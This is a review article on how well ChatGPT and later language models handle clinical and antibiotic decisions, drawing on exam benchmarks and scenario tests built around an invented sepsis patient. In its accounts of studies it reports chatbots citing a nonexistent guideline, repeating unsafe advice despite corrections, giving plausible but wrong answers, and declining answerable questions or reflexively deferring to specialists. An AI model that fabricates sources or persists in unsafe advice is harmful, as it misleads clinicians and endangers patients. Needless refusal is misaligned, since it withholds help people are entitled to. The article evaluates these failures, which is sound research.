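# How reliable are ChatGPT and GPT-4 in clinical and antibiotic decisions? Evidence from scenario-based tests

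## How a chatbot answers a clinical question, and what an antibiotic decision requires

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece from a set of likely continuations. Its developers train it on very large amounts of text. A chatbot is an LLM that people use through a conversation. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are two of the models that have run it. Since 2023, doctors and researchers have typed patients' cases into ChatGPT and its successors to find out whether the advice is safe to follow. If it is, a chatbot could serve as clinical decision support, which is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician.

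Many of these tests concern infections, especially antibiotics. Doctors usually choose the first antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the bacterium, and both too little and too much treatment can harm the patient. In the first infection tests, in 2023, the answers were fluent but overlooked important facts, drew poor conclusions and changed when the researchers asked again. These problems arise partly from the way an LLM produces text and partly from how much an antibiotic decision involves.

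### From training text to an answer

A chatbot's language model generates text by predicting likely next words. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's completions are close to random. Training gradually adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model, over millions of sentences until "right", "around" and "back" become likely completions and most other words do not. The finished model contains weights that reflect patterns in the texts, not copies of them. When a doctor asks how much of an antibiotic to give a patient with failing kidneys, the model on its own does not look up a dosing table. It generates words that tend to follow such a question, based on those patterns. The answer is often right because many medical publications agree with each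 other. Where the published texts are sparse or out of date, the answer can be wrong and still read just as smoothly.

The designers of MYCIN, an early program for choosing antibiotics, wrote its medical rules by hand in "if–then" form and made it able to display the reasons for a recommendation (Caliman-Sturdza, Gheorghita and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care*). An LLM contains no such list of rules for a doctor to inspect.

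After this first stage, a model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. The second stage uses human judgement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by OpenAI researchers, describes the method, in which people compare several outputs and their preferences become a reward signal for further training. OpenAI (2022) explained at ChatGPT's launch that trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative answers by quality, and a reward model built from these rankings supplied the signal.

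This stage rewards the answers that trainers prefer, which are not always true. OpenAI's launch post listed the side effects. Trainers liked longer answers that looked comprehensive, so ChatGPT became wordy. The reward process had "no source of truth", and ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. Training it to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. When a question was ambiguous, it usually guessed the meaning instead of asking for clarification. This may be the most serious problem for clinical use, since an infection specialist called about a sick patient normally begins by asking questions. The list describes ChatGPT in 2022, and only tests of newer models can show how much of it still applies.

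The last part of the process is sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. For example, if the model gives 60% to one drug and 30% to another after "the best first antibiotic is" (invented numbers), then of ten doctors who enter the same case, about six will see the first drug and about three the second. Each answer then justifies its own drug, because the model chooses each later word to fit the words already written.

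Programmers can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Answers can vary even then, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to the servers. A server processes many users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because the numbers are rounded, the order slightly affects the sum. These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is picked, and all the text after that token may differ. Wording can also change the answer. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it reported that the model could claim not to know an answer and then get it right after a slight rephrasing.

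### What someone has to supply

An LLM learns from general medical text during training. Unless someone supplies them, it has no access to the patient's chart, the findings of a physical examination or the hospital's own resistance rates, which measure how often local bacteria survive each antibiotic. Some of this information is becoming easier to supply. Broderick (2026), in *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*, reported in September 2026 that healthcare organisations could make such a connection. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes clinicians asking questions about the chart from inside ChatGPT for Healthcare, the edition for medical organisations. In both cases, the hospital must first set up the link. Developers can also add a retrieval step, which fetches passages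 from chosen documents, such as a local guideline, before the model answers.

A doctor at the bedside who becomes suspicious can lift the dressing and look, but a chatbot that receives a typed case depends on the typist having already noticed what matters. Connecting the chatbot to other data sources does not provide findings from an examination that nobody has done.

### One patient, step by step

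The example in this section is an invented patient, a 66-year-old woman who had bowel surgery eight days ago. She receives nutrition through a central venous catheter, a thin tube that runs into a large vein in her neck. In the evening she has shaking chills, a temperature of 39.2 °C, falling blood pressure and some confusion. Her kidneys work at about half the normal rate, and her chart is marked "penicillin allergy". Two public frameworks cover the decisions that follow. *Start smart then focus* (2023) is the toolkit for hospitals in England, and *The Four Moments of Antibiotic Decision Making* (2019) is from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

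Both begin with whether she has an infection that antibiotics can treat. Fever after surgery has other causes, such as blood clots and drug reactions. In *Mapping the decision pathways of acute infection management in secondary care*, UK hospital doctors reported starting with a rough estimate of infection risk, then considering vital signs, then symptoms and signs that locate the infection, and then investigations such as C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. This woman's chills, blood pressure and catheter make a bloodstream infection likely. A chatbot's advice can go wrong at this step if the typed case leaves out the catheter. Asking "which antibiotic?" skips the step by assuming she has an infection.

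The doctor must next decide whether she needs an antibiotic now. If a patient is stable and there is no convincing evidence of bacterial infection, doctors may wait for test results. She is not stable, so advice to wait would be dangerous.

The doctor therefore starts empirical therapy, which means antibiotics chosen before anyone knows the organism. They have to cover *Staphylococcus aureus*, a skin bacterium that often infects catheters, and gut bacteria, since the bowel may be leaking. According to the surgical societies' *WSES/GAIS/SIS-E/WSIS/AAST global clinical pathways for patients with intra-abdominal infections*, the choice should depend on local epidemiology, the patient's own risk of resistant bacteria, and the severity and source of the illness. A chatbot without the hospital's resistance rates may recommend a drug that would work in an average hospital but fails in this one.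 The allergy note can also mislead, because more than 90% of patients with a penicillin allergy label are not truly allergic, according to *Start smart then focus*. If this woman's "allergy" was a mild rash in childhood, accepting the label would deny her the best drugs. Ignoring it without asking about her history could, rarely, provoke a severe reaction.

The tests happen in the same half hour. A nurse draws at least two sets of blood cultures before the first dose, though the team should not delay treatment in severe sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) to get them. A scan of the abdomen can show a leak or an abscess. If the advice names a sensible drug but omits the cultures, the harm shows only later, when nobody can tell which bacterium to target.

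The decision also involves source control, which means physically removing the origin of the infection. In this case, clinicians remove the catheter, and a surgeon or radiologist drains any abscess the scan shows. Many severe infections do not improve without source control, however good the antibiotic, but it is easy to omit when answering a question about drugs.

After a day or two the laboratory reports *Staphylococcus aureus*, and then the antibiogram, the list of antibiotics to which the organism is susceptible or resistant. Caliman-Sturdza and colleagues report that final susceptibility results can take up to 72 hours. This organism is susceptible to flucloxacillin, a narrow-spectrum penicillin, so the doctor can move to definitive therapy, replacing the broad combination with one targeted drug. That may be flucloxacillin itself or, if doubt about the allergy remains, cefazolin, a related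 drug that most such patients tolerate. The antibiogram alone is not enough to choose the drug, because it may also list clindamycin as active, and clindamycin is a poor first choice for this organism in the blood. A chatbot's advice can be wrong because it recommends a drug only for being listed as active, or because it continues the broad combination when the patient looks better.

The dose depends on the patient's weight and kidney function. Vancomycin, a common first drug when a catheter infection is likely, builds up when the kidneys work poorly. Too much can injure them further, and too little may not clear the bacteria. If nobody enters the kidney results, the chatbot will most likely suggest a standard adult dose.

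*Start smart then focus* limits antibiotic courses to five to seven days unless a guideline or an infection specialist advises otherwise. *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood is an exception. It is usually treated for at least 14 days from the first clear blood culture, or for four to six weeks if the bacteria have settled on a heart valve, so she also needs an ultrasound scan of the heart.

Finally, someone has to review the prescription. The English toolkit sets the review at 48 to 72 hours and lists five possible outcomes: stop, change the drug, refer the patient to a service outside the ward, extend the course, or switch from a drip to tablets. AHRQ advises prescribers to ask every day whether they can stop or narrow the drugs. Prescribers are often reluctant to alter a colleague's prescription. A chatbot consulted only on the first evening contributes nothing to the review unless someone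 gives it the new results.

### Harm in both directions

For a patient like this one, the immediate danger is undertreatment. In severe infection, delayed treatment is associated with higher hospital mortality. *Challenges and applications of artificial intelligence in infectious diseases and antimicrobial resistance* (Cesaro, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the initial drugs are ineffective in more than 20% of sepsis cases. The studies that *Start smart then focus* draws on link initial treatment that follows guidelines to a 35% lower relative risk of death.

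Giving everyone the broadest drugs for a long time also causes harm. Overtreatment is treatment that would work but is broader or longer than the patient needs. It disturbs the gut's normal bacteria, which makes it easier for *Clostridioides difficile*, a cause of severe diarrhoea, to multiply, and it favours bacteria that survive the drug. Antimicrobial stewardship is the organised effort to use antibiotics only when patients need them, and as narrowly and briefly as is safe. The toolkit also cites a 56% lower relative risk of death where doctors reviewed and revised treatment. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because doctors narrow treatment most readily in patients who are already recovering.

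Some of the harm falls on people other than the patient. Cesaro and colleagues cite 4.71 million deaths associated with antimicrobial resistance in 2021 and a forecast of 8.22 million for 2050. "Associated" deaths are the wider of the two usual counts, because they include everyone who died with a resistant infection, whether or not the resistance caused the death. A grader who asks only whether a chatbot's advice would have cured the patient will miss this harm.

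### Too few specialists

Infection specialists are trained to strike this balance, but many hospitals cannot call one. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 31 studies, notes that over 80% of US counties have no infectious-disease physician and that many training posts go unfilled. Infections account for roughly a tenth of US outpatient visits, so other doctors make most antibiotic decisions.

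Doctors also make mistakes in these decisions. *Tractable targets for meropenem-sparing antimicrobial stewardship interventions* covers hospital patients who received meropenem, a very broad antibiotic that hospitals try to reserve. Doctors had taken no blood cultures in 29% of the cases, and 28% of the patients needed source control after the move to meropenem. Specialists saw only 20% of the patients at the bedside. They advised stopping or switching the drug in eight of the 17 bedside cases outside the infectious diseases unit. The median course in those 17 cases was four days, compared with seven in the whole group. The numbers are small and specialists may have seen a different kind of patient, but the findings explain the appeal of a program that answers at any hour. A fair test therefore has to compare a chatbot with the care patients really get as well as with an ideal consultation.

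### What a scenario test is

Most of the evidence comes from scenario tests, also called vignette studies. A researcher writes a short patient case with a question, enters it into the chatbot as a prompt and saves the answer. Graders, usually infection specialists, then mark the answer, for example as appropriate, incomplete or harmful. The marks are hard to interpret without a comparator, such as a specialist's answer or a guideline. Of the 31 studies that Gorenshtein and colleagues reviewed, eight compared the models with infection specialists, eight with guidelines and 13 with other LLMs, and two had no comparator. Twenty-one used written or synthetic cases and ten used real clinical data. The smallest study had six vignettes and the largest had 4,786 patients.

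A researcher could turn the woman with the catheter into such a case in five lines, and the wording would affect the result. The description "eight days after bowel surgery, with a central venous catheter" includes two likely sources of infection that "febrile inpatient" omits. The question "How would you manage this patient?" leaves room for source control in the answer, unlike "Which antibiotic?" Researchers also decide whether the chatbot may ask for more information and how many times to repeat the prompt.

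### The models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

The model version matters as much as the case. ChatGPT began with GPT-3.5 in November 2022, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Most of the early infection tests used one of these two. GPT-4o, a faster successor, came out in May 2024. On 12 September 2024, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. The o3 model followed in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, as Schoon (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world's most intelligent and aligned model'*. On 16 November, OpenAI announced improved clinical answers for its hospital edition in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. The software tracker endoflife.date lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as released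 the next day.

Medical publishing moves more slowly than model releases. Twenty of the 31 studies in the review by Gorenshtein and colleagues tested GPT-4 or GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, five days before the review appeared.

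## What examination scores say about clinical ability

ChatGPT's reputation in medicine began with examinations. The most important was the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a three-step test that doctors must pass before they can practise unsupervised in the US. Candidates need to get about 60% of the multiple-choice questions right to pass.

### From a borderline pass to saturation

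Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT on about 350 official sample questions released in June 2022, after the model's training data ended. With the questions worded as in the examination, ChatGPT scored 55.8%, 59.1% and 61.3% on the three steps, and the researchers concluded that it performed at or near the pass mark. These scores exclude answers that the physician graders classed as indeterminate, meaning neither right nor wrong. Including those answers in the total, as would happen for a human candidate, lowers the scores to 36.1%, 56.9% and 55.7%.

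In the same month, Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023) reported in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?* that ChatGPT scored 64.4% and 57.8% on the examiners' free questions for the first two steps. On a commercial question bank that students use for revision, it scored 44% and 42%, and it missed all nine of the hardest first-step questions. It gave a logical-sounding explanation for every answer to the free questions, including the 74 that were wrong. In one error the paper describes, ChatGPT advised antibiotics for sinusitis on the grounds that most cases are bacterial, when most are viral. A reader who did not know this would have had little reason to doubt the advice.

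GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on specialty examinations. On five years of Japanese ophthalmology board questions, GPT-3.5 scored 22.4% and GPT-4 scored 45.8%, while the doctors who sat them scored 65.7% (*Performance of ChatGPT in Board Examinations for Specialists in the Japanese Ophthalmology*). In *Assessing ChatGPT Performance in the Brazilian Infectious Disease Specialist Certification Examination*, Fernandes, Souto and colleagues (2023) tested both models on the 2022 examination. GPT-3.5 scored 53.95% and GPT-4 scored 73.68%, according to *Evaluating AI performance in infectious disease education*.

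GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the licensing questions. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested both models on two sets of official practice questions, with five solved examples before each question. GPT-4 averaged about 87% on both sets, and GPT-3.5 averaged 54% and 59%. The researchers worked at Microsoft and OpenAI, so they had an interest in the outcome, but later results support the size of the gain.

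When GPT-4 assigned its chosen answers an average probability of 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar average probability. GPT-4's closer match between probability and accuracy is a real safety gain, but someone chatting with ChatGPT sees only the text, not these probabilities.

By 2026, leading models scored almost the same on licensing questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 current models on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. On MedQA, a benchmark of USMLE-style questions, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna both scored 94.7%, compared with 87% for human experts and 86.1% for GPT-4 in 2023. The GPT-4 score matches the one Nori and colleagues reported for the model before its final training. The public version scored 81.4%, so the gain for users is larger. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model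 from 2024, also passed, with 67.5%.

Results from other countries' examinations are similar. Four models from 2025, including GPT-5, scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese national examination (*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*). In *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026), all five commercial models passed the Korean licensing examinations for 2022 and 2023.

Models can still improve on some medical question sets. On MedMCQA, which is drawn from Indian entrance exams, the best model in Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison scored 83.8%, while experts scored 90%. On PubMedQA, which tests whether a model can tell if a study's abstract supports a conclusion, the best score has barely risen since GPT-4. Infectious disease may also be harder for models than general medicine. In April 2025, GPT-4o scored 71.4% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.9% on Poland's specialist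 exam in the field, where the pass mark is 60.5% (*Performance of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in the Polish Infectious Diseases Specialty Exam*).

### Infection questions without a patient

Doctors and patients do not usually ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. Tunçer and Güçlü (2024), in *How Reliable is ChatGPT as a Novel Consultant in Infectious Diseases*, put 200 questions in Turkish to the September 2023 version of GPT-4. The public had asked 93 of them on social media, and the researchers drew the other 107 from treatment guidelines. (The abstract reverses these numbers.) Two infection specialists graded the answers, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4's answers were completely correct for 92% of the social-media questions but only 69% of the guideline questions. Most of the other guideline answers were correct but insufficient, and ten of the 107 were misleading or wrong.

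The gap probably arises because language models can learn answers to the public's questions from many websites, while a guideline recommendation may depend on one threshold or exception. The type of question also distorts comparisons between diseases. Tuberculosis had the highest score, 90%, but all 19 of its questions came from social media. Cakir, Caglar and colleagues (2024) found a smaller gap for urinary infections, with scores of 96.2% on public questions and 89.7% on guideline questions.

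In *Let's Have a Chat*, Kufel, Hanrahan and colleagues (2024) used questions closer to hospital work. They wrote 100 questions of the kind that clinicians ask infection pharmacists, about choosing, dosing and monitoring drugs, and entered each into GPT-3.5 once. Five specialist pharmacists rated every answer, and 41.8% of their ratings were "useful", meaning that a clinician could rely on the answer without consulting another source. On scales from 0 to 10, the median was 7 for correctness, 8 for safety and 5 for completeness, so the most common weakness was missing information. In 67 of the 100 answers, GPT-3.5 advised consulting a specialist, a pharmacist or another professional, which is little help to a doctor who is using a chatbot because no such person is available.

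The pharmacists often disagreed about usefulness. Their kappa was only 0.379, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes their ratings hard to compare with those from a later study, in which Koh and colleagues put the same 100 questions to GPT-4o with more detailed prompts. Koh's two raters, both infection physicians, judged 93% of the answers useful, while median scores for correctness and safety stayed at 7 and 8. Kufel, MacDougall and colleagues (2025), in *Reply*, suspected that the physicians had applied an easier standard, and they found errors among the GPT-4o answers. One advised against cefazolin before surgery in a patient with a severe penicillin allergy, although such patients can have it. Another cited a nonexistent guideline on epidural abscess, an infection beside the spinal cord. GPT-4o was very likely better than GPT-3.5,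 but not by as much as the rise in useful answers from 42% to 93% suggests.

### Theory and cases in the same study

Those results come from different questions and different graders, so they cannot show whether a chatbot that does well on theory also does well with patients. De Vito, Geremia and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing ChatGPT's theoretical knowledge and prescriptive accuracy in bacterial infections*, tested both in one study. Three specialists wrote 72 questions on infected heart valves, bloodstream infection, pneumonia and abdominal infection, split equally among true-or-false questions, open questions, and written cases with an antibiogram. Four final-year residents and four specialists answered all 72. They could look things up but not use a chatbot.

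The researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to a second version of GPT-4 that they had supplied with guidelines, trials and reviews on the four topics. Experts graded the answers without knowing who had written them, although a chatbot's style may have been easy to recognise.

All four groups got about 70% of the true-or-false questions right. On the hardest of these, GPT-4 scored 37.5%, against 68.7% for the specialists, but GPT-4's score represents only three correct answers out of eight. On the open questions, both versions of GPT-4 clearly outscored the doctors. The graders found significant parts missing from 36 of the specialists' 96 answers and from only one of GPT-4's 24. Some of this difference may be due to GPT-4 writing longer answers, because a specialist answering dozens of questions has reason to be brief.

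GPT-4 had been well ahead of the doctors, but it fell well behind them on the cases. Respondents had to work out from the antibiogram how the bacterium was resisting the drugs. Some bacteria, for example, make an enzyme that destroys a whole family of antibiotics. The mechanism matters because a newer drug may block one such enzyme and fail against another.

| Results from De Vito and colleagues | Residents | Specialists | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with guidelines |
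|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions: fully or almost fully correct | 43% | 26% | 67% | 75% |
| Cases: resistance mechanism wrong | 17.7% | 16.7% | 45.8% | 20.8% |
| Cases: resistance mechanism fully correct | 28.1% | 27.1% | 8.4% | 20.8% |

GPT-4 named the wrong mechanism in 11 of 24 cases. Both versions also chose wrong or unnecessarily broad drugs more often than the doctors did. They tended to recommend colistin, an old antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, where experts preferred newer drugs such as cefiderocol. They also tended to recommend courses that were too long. The researchers suggest that the models reproduce older and longer regimens because these are more common in published studies.

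These numbers are small. The differences between the four groups in naming the mechanism (p = 0.053) and choosing the drug (p = 0.068) fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (0.05), while the difference in duration reached it (p = 0.022). The specialists got the mechanism fully right in only 27% of answers, so either the cases were very hard or some of the expected answers were debatable. Even so, GPT-4 answered theory questions better than the specialists but read antibiograms worse, and an examination of theory alone would have ranked it first. De Vito's group went on to compare 14 models on antibiotic prescribing in 2025.

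### Why a multiple-choice score overstates clinical ability

A multiple-choice question gives the test-taker findings that a doctor would have to gather, and it narrows the choice of answers. For example, a question about the woman with the infected catheter might state that she has *Staphylococcus aureus* in her blood, that her penicillin "allergy" was a mild childhood rash, and that the organism is susceptible to cefazolin and clindamycin. It would then ask which of four drugs, including cefazolin, is best.

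In a multiple-choice question with four options, a model can compare the options and rule out the poor ones, and even a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Nananukul and Kejriwal measured how much this helps by hiding the options from 12 models on 2,576 questions. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model without options, dropped from about 90% to about 66%. Two models that Google had adapted for medicine lost the most, which suggests that their medical training had made them better at choosing answers than at producing them.

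Part of that fall may come from the marking. Another language model compared each free answer with the single official one, but some examination questions have several defensible answers without the options. An independent expert, a veterinarian, checked 50 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 49. This supports the marking against the official answers, but not the official answers themselves. In 2023, Kung and colleagues also removed the options from their questions, but physicians marked the answers, and ChatGPT did about as well as it had with them, or better. Options do give an advantage, but its size depends on the questions and the graders.

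In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. The medicine in each question stayed the same, so a model that had worked out the answer for itself should have chosen the new option.

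All six models did worse. The two reasoning models lost the least, with DeepSeek-R1 falling from 92.6% to 83.8% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%.

Bedi and colleagues read this as evidence of pattern matching, meaning that the models pick the option that usually goes with such a case. That is a reasonable reading, but they did not give the altered questions to doctors, who might also find it harder to reject every named option than to recognise a good one. This situation occurs on wards, for instance when a doctor asks a chatbot to choose between two antibiotics and neither is suitable. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tested both models and physicians, using questions that tempt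 the reader towards a familiar but wrong answer. OpenAI's o1 and models from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek did poorly compared with the physicians and were overconfident.

The examiner has also selected the facts. The question about the woman with the catheter mentions her childhood rash because somebody asked her about the allergy, and it leaves out the dozens of normal results in her chart. Each detail is included for a reason, which can help a model find the answer. Nori and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered 70% to 80% of the questions that referred to a picture or graph, without being able to see it. One of these questions referred to a photograph of the gullet of a man with ten years of heartburn, and the text alone was enough to identify acid reflux.

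A doctor usually has to decide while facts are still coming in. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, Arya Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 standard cases, revealing each case in stages. The models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possible diagnoses, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). For an infection, the first antibiotic has to cover the possibilities on that early list.

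The questions may also have been in a model's training data, since many of them are on public websites. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9.3%. A successful reconstruction does not prove that a model had memorised the question, because four distinctive options can be enough to infer it.

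On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of those they could not. This gap may be partly because some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct, so familiarity explains at most a small part of the high scores. Nori and colleagues had looked for memorised licensing questions in GPT-4 by a different method and found none, although they noted that their method could miss some.

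Finally, the score does not measure what an answer leaves out. A candidate who ticks "cefazolin" gets full marks without mentioning the need to remove the catheter, repeat the blood cultures, scan the heart and decide when to stop treatment. In the catheter case, several of these omissions could kill the patient even though the drug is right.

In newer tests, physicians list what a good answer must contain, and graders mark free-text advice against that list. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) describes one such test, HealthBench, from 2025. Leading models scored only 32% on its hardest subset, whose cases were chosen because models do badly on them. NOHARM, another benchmark, counts harmful omissions as well as harmful recommendations.

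### What a good score is still worth

A low exam score is still a good reason for a hospital to reject a model. A model that does not know which drugs treat *Staphylococcus aureus* cannot advise safely on the woman with the catheter, however well someone describes her. Knowledge also helped with cases in the study by De Vito and colleagues, where the version of GPT-4 that had guidelines named the wrong mechanism in five cases, compared with 11 for the version without them.

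As examination scores have risen, performance on harder tasks has improved too. In Rao's staged cases, newer reasoning models did better than earlier ones, although epocrates describes the improvement as incremental. In the test by Bedi and colleagues, the two reasoning models started with high scores and lost the least when the correct option was removed. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared each developer's larger model with its smaller one, the larger models led by 10.1 points with the answer options visible and by 13.4 points without them, so the multiple-choice format had understated their advantage.

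The evidence fits the view that a model needs both medical knowledge and the ability to apply it to several facts at once. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* tested models on questions ranging from simple ones to ones that need several steps of clinical judgement. Most models did well on the simple questions and worse as the number of steps increased. Only a few, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did well throughout. Licensing exam scores would hardly have distinguished those few from the rest, so a hospital choosing between two models that both score above 90% on such exams needs to test them on cases like its own.

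## The first infection scenario tests of ChatGPT

In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch, *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* published a two-page letter by Howard, Hope and Gerada (2023), *ChatGPT and antimicrobial advice: the end of the consulting infection doctor?* A consulting infection doctor is a specialist who advises other doctors about infections. The three University of Liverpool researchers concluded that ChatGPT did not mean the end of this role, and they named three deficits that researchers still use to describe what goes wrong.

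### Eight invented patients

Howard and colleagues put eight hypothetical infection scenarios to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They judged the answers for appropriateness, consistency, safety and antimicrobial stewardship, but did not give a percentage of correct answers. Kufel and colleagues, who summarised Howard's letter before running their own test, call it a narrative account.

Published descriptions of the cases differ. The University of Liverpool's *Could ChatGPT replace GPs in infection consulting scenarios?* describes them as problems that people commonly take to their doctor, such as a chest infection. Nguyen, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *GP or ChatGPT?*, count nine scenarios instead of eight and place all but one entirely in hospital. Eight is probably right, since the university and two later papers agree on it. Nguyen's group may be closer on the setting, because De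 Vito and colleagues report that ChatGPT proposed colistin and tigecycline in the Liverpool test, and doctors mostly keep those drugs for hospital infections that resist the usual antibiotics. The letter is therefore probably better evidence about hospital consultations than about family practice.

### What ChatGPT got right

ChatGPT's answers were coherent and summarised the cases accurately. It recommended antibiotics only when there was evidence of bacterial infection, a decision that doctors often get wrong. The drugs it chose were generally active against the likely bacteria, and its advice considered whether the patient was improving on treatment.

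The colistin and tigecycline recommendations show the limits of that success. Both drugs can work against highly resistant bacteria, so a grader could fairly call the choice active, but US regulators warn of higher mortality with tigecycline. De Vito and colleagues note that ChatGPT did not recommend two newer drugs, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam, much as GPT-4 tended to recommend older drugs in their own test. They add that ChatGPT could not search the internet at the time. That cannot fully explain the omission, because US regulators had approved both drugs by 2019, before GPT-3.5's training data ended.

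Most answers also carried a disclaimer advising the reader to consult an infection specialist. This is sensible advice, but it helps a reader spot unreliable answers only if it appears more often with them. In Kufel and colleagues' test of 100 pharmacy questions, GPT-3.5 recommended consulting someone in 62.5% of its answers to easy questions, 71.9% for medium ones and 75% for hard ones, a difference small enough to be chance. The pharmacists rated its answers to medium and hard questions as less safe than its answers to easy ones. With only 12 hard questions, the study could have missed a real rise in warnings, but warnings on most of the easy answers give a doctor little help in spotting the dangerous ones.

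### Where the advice went wrong

The quality of ChatGPT's advice on treatment length varied, especially when source control was a factor. Choosing the length is hard because it depends on source control. A few more days of antibiotics are often enough once a surgeon has fully drained an abdominal abscess, whereas an undrained abscess may need weeks of treatment and still not heal. A recommendation that ignores drainage can therefore be too short or too long.

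ChatGPT often failed to distinguish serious contraindications (reasons not to give a drug) from minor ones. For example, a previous life-threatening reaction to penicillin ordinarily rules out giving it, but a previous upset stomach does not. If an answer lists both as equal concerns, the doctor has to work out which is serious, and doctors who need to ask ChatGPT may be less able to do that.

Some of ChatGPT's plans contradicted its own advice. It also gave unsafe advice in complex scenarios and when the question left out an important fact. *The Role of ChatGPT and AI Chatbots in Optimizing Antibiotic Therapy* (Antonie, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT sometimes entered "failure modes", in which it kept giving unsafe advice despite repeated corrections. This may happen partly because a chatbot bases each reply on the earlier conversation, including any unsafe plan it has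 already given.

ChatGPT also tended to treat the choice of antibiotic as the main problem in every scenario. The University of Liverpool compares this with an assumption that doctors often make at the start of a consultation. Antonie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the questions may have steered the answers towards drugs. The results in the letter cannot show which explanation is right. To find out, a researcher would have to present each case twice, once with a narrow question and once with an open one.

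### Situational awareness, inference and consistency

Howard and colleagues concluded that the largest barriers to using ChatGPT in clinical practice were deficits in situational awareness, inference and consistency. The invented cases below illustrate the first two.

Situational awareness here means recognizing the relevant facts about the patient and the setting, including unstated ones. Suppose a doctor tells a chatbot that a 28-year-old woman has a bladder infection and asks for a treatment. Trimethoprim is a common choice, but doctors avoid it in early pregnancy because it interferes with folate, a vitamin the embryo needs. A specialist would ask whether she could be pregnant. If the chatbot recommends trimethoprim without raising the question, its advice would suit most such patients but could cause harm if she is in early pregnancy.

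Inference means drawing the right clinical conclusion from the facts given. Suppose the typed case describes a man with an eight-centimetre liver abscess who still has a fever after five days on an antibiotic to which the bacteria are susceptible. These facts favour draining the abscess, because antibiotics work poorly inside a large collection of pus. A chatbot that recommends a broader antibiotic instead has made an inference error, because the case included the information it needed.

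Consistency means giving the same advice when someone repeats a case or rewords it without changing the medicine. *ChatGPT and mycosis*, published soon after the Liverpool letter, tested ChatGPT on fungal infections. The researchers asked it twice about a patient with cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain, who could not tolerate amphotericin, a standard drug for the first phase of treatment. The first answer gave correct alternatives, but the second did not match it. ChatGPT can also be inconsistent within a single conversation, as in the Liverpool test, where its plans contradicted its earlier advice.

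A tester can tell the deficits apart by changing one thing at a time. If adding "she is eight weeks pregnant" to the bladder case corrects the advice, the problem was situational awareness. If the advice is still wrong when the question includes every relevant fact, the problem is inference. To measure inconsistency, the tester has to enter the same case more than once.

One bad answer can fit more than one label. When ChatGPT recommended an unsuitable length of treatment for an infection that needed draining, it may have overlooked the drainage, or mentioned it without adjusting the length. It might also have given a different number of days if the researchers had asked again. The answers that listed contraindications without ranking them fall between situational awareness and inference, because they included the relevant facts but gave them the wrong weight.

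Consistency also differs from the other two because it is not good by itself. A chatbot that says ten times out of ten that the man with the liver abscess only needs to change antibiotics is consistent but unsafe. In the failures that Antonie and colleagues describe, the danger was that the chatbot kept repeating unsafe advice.

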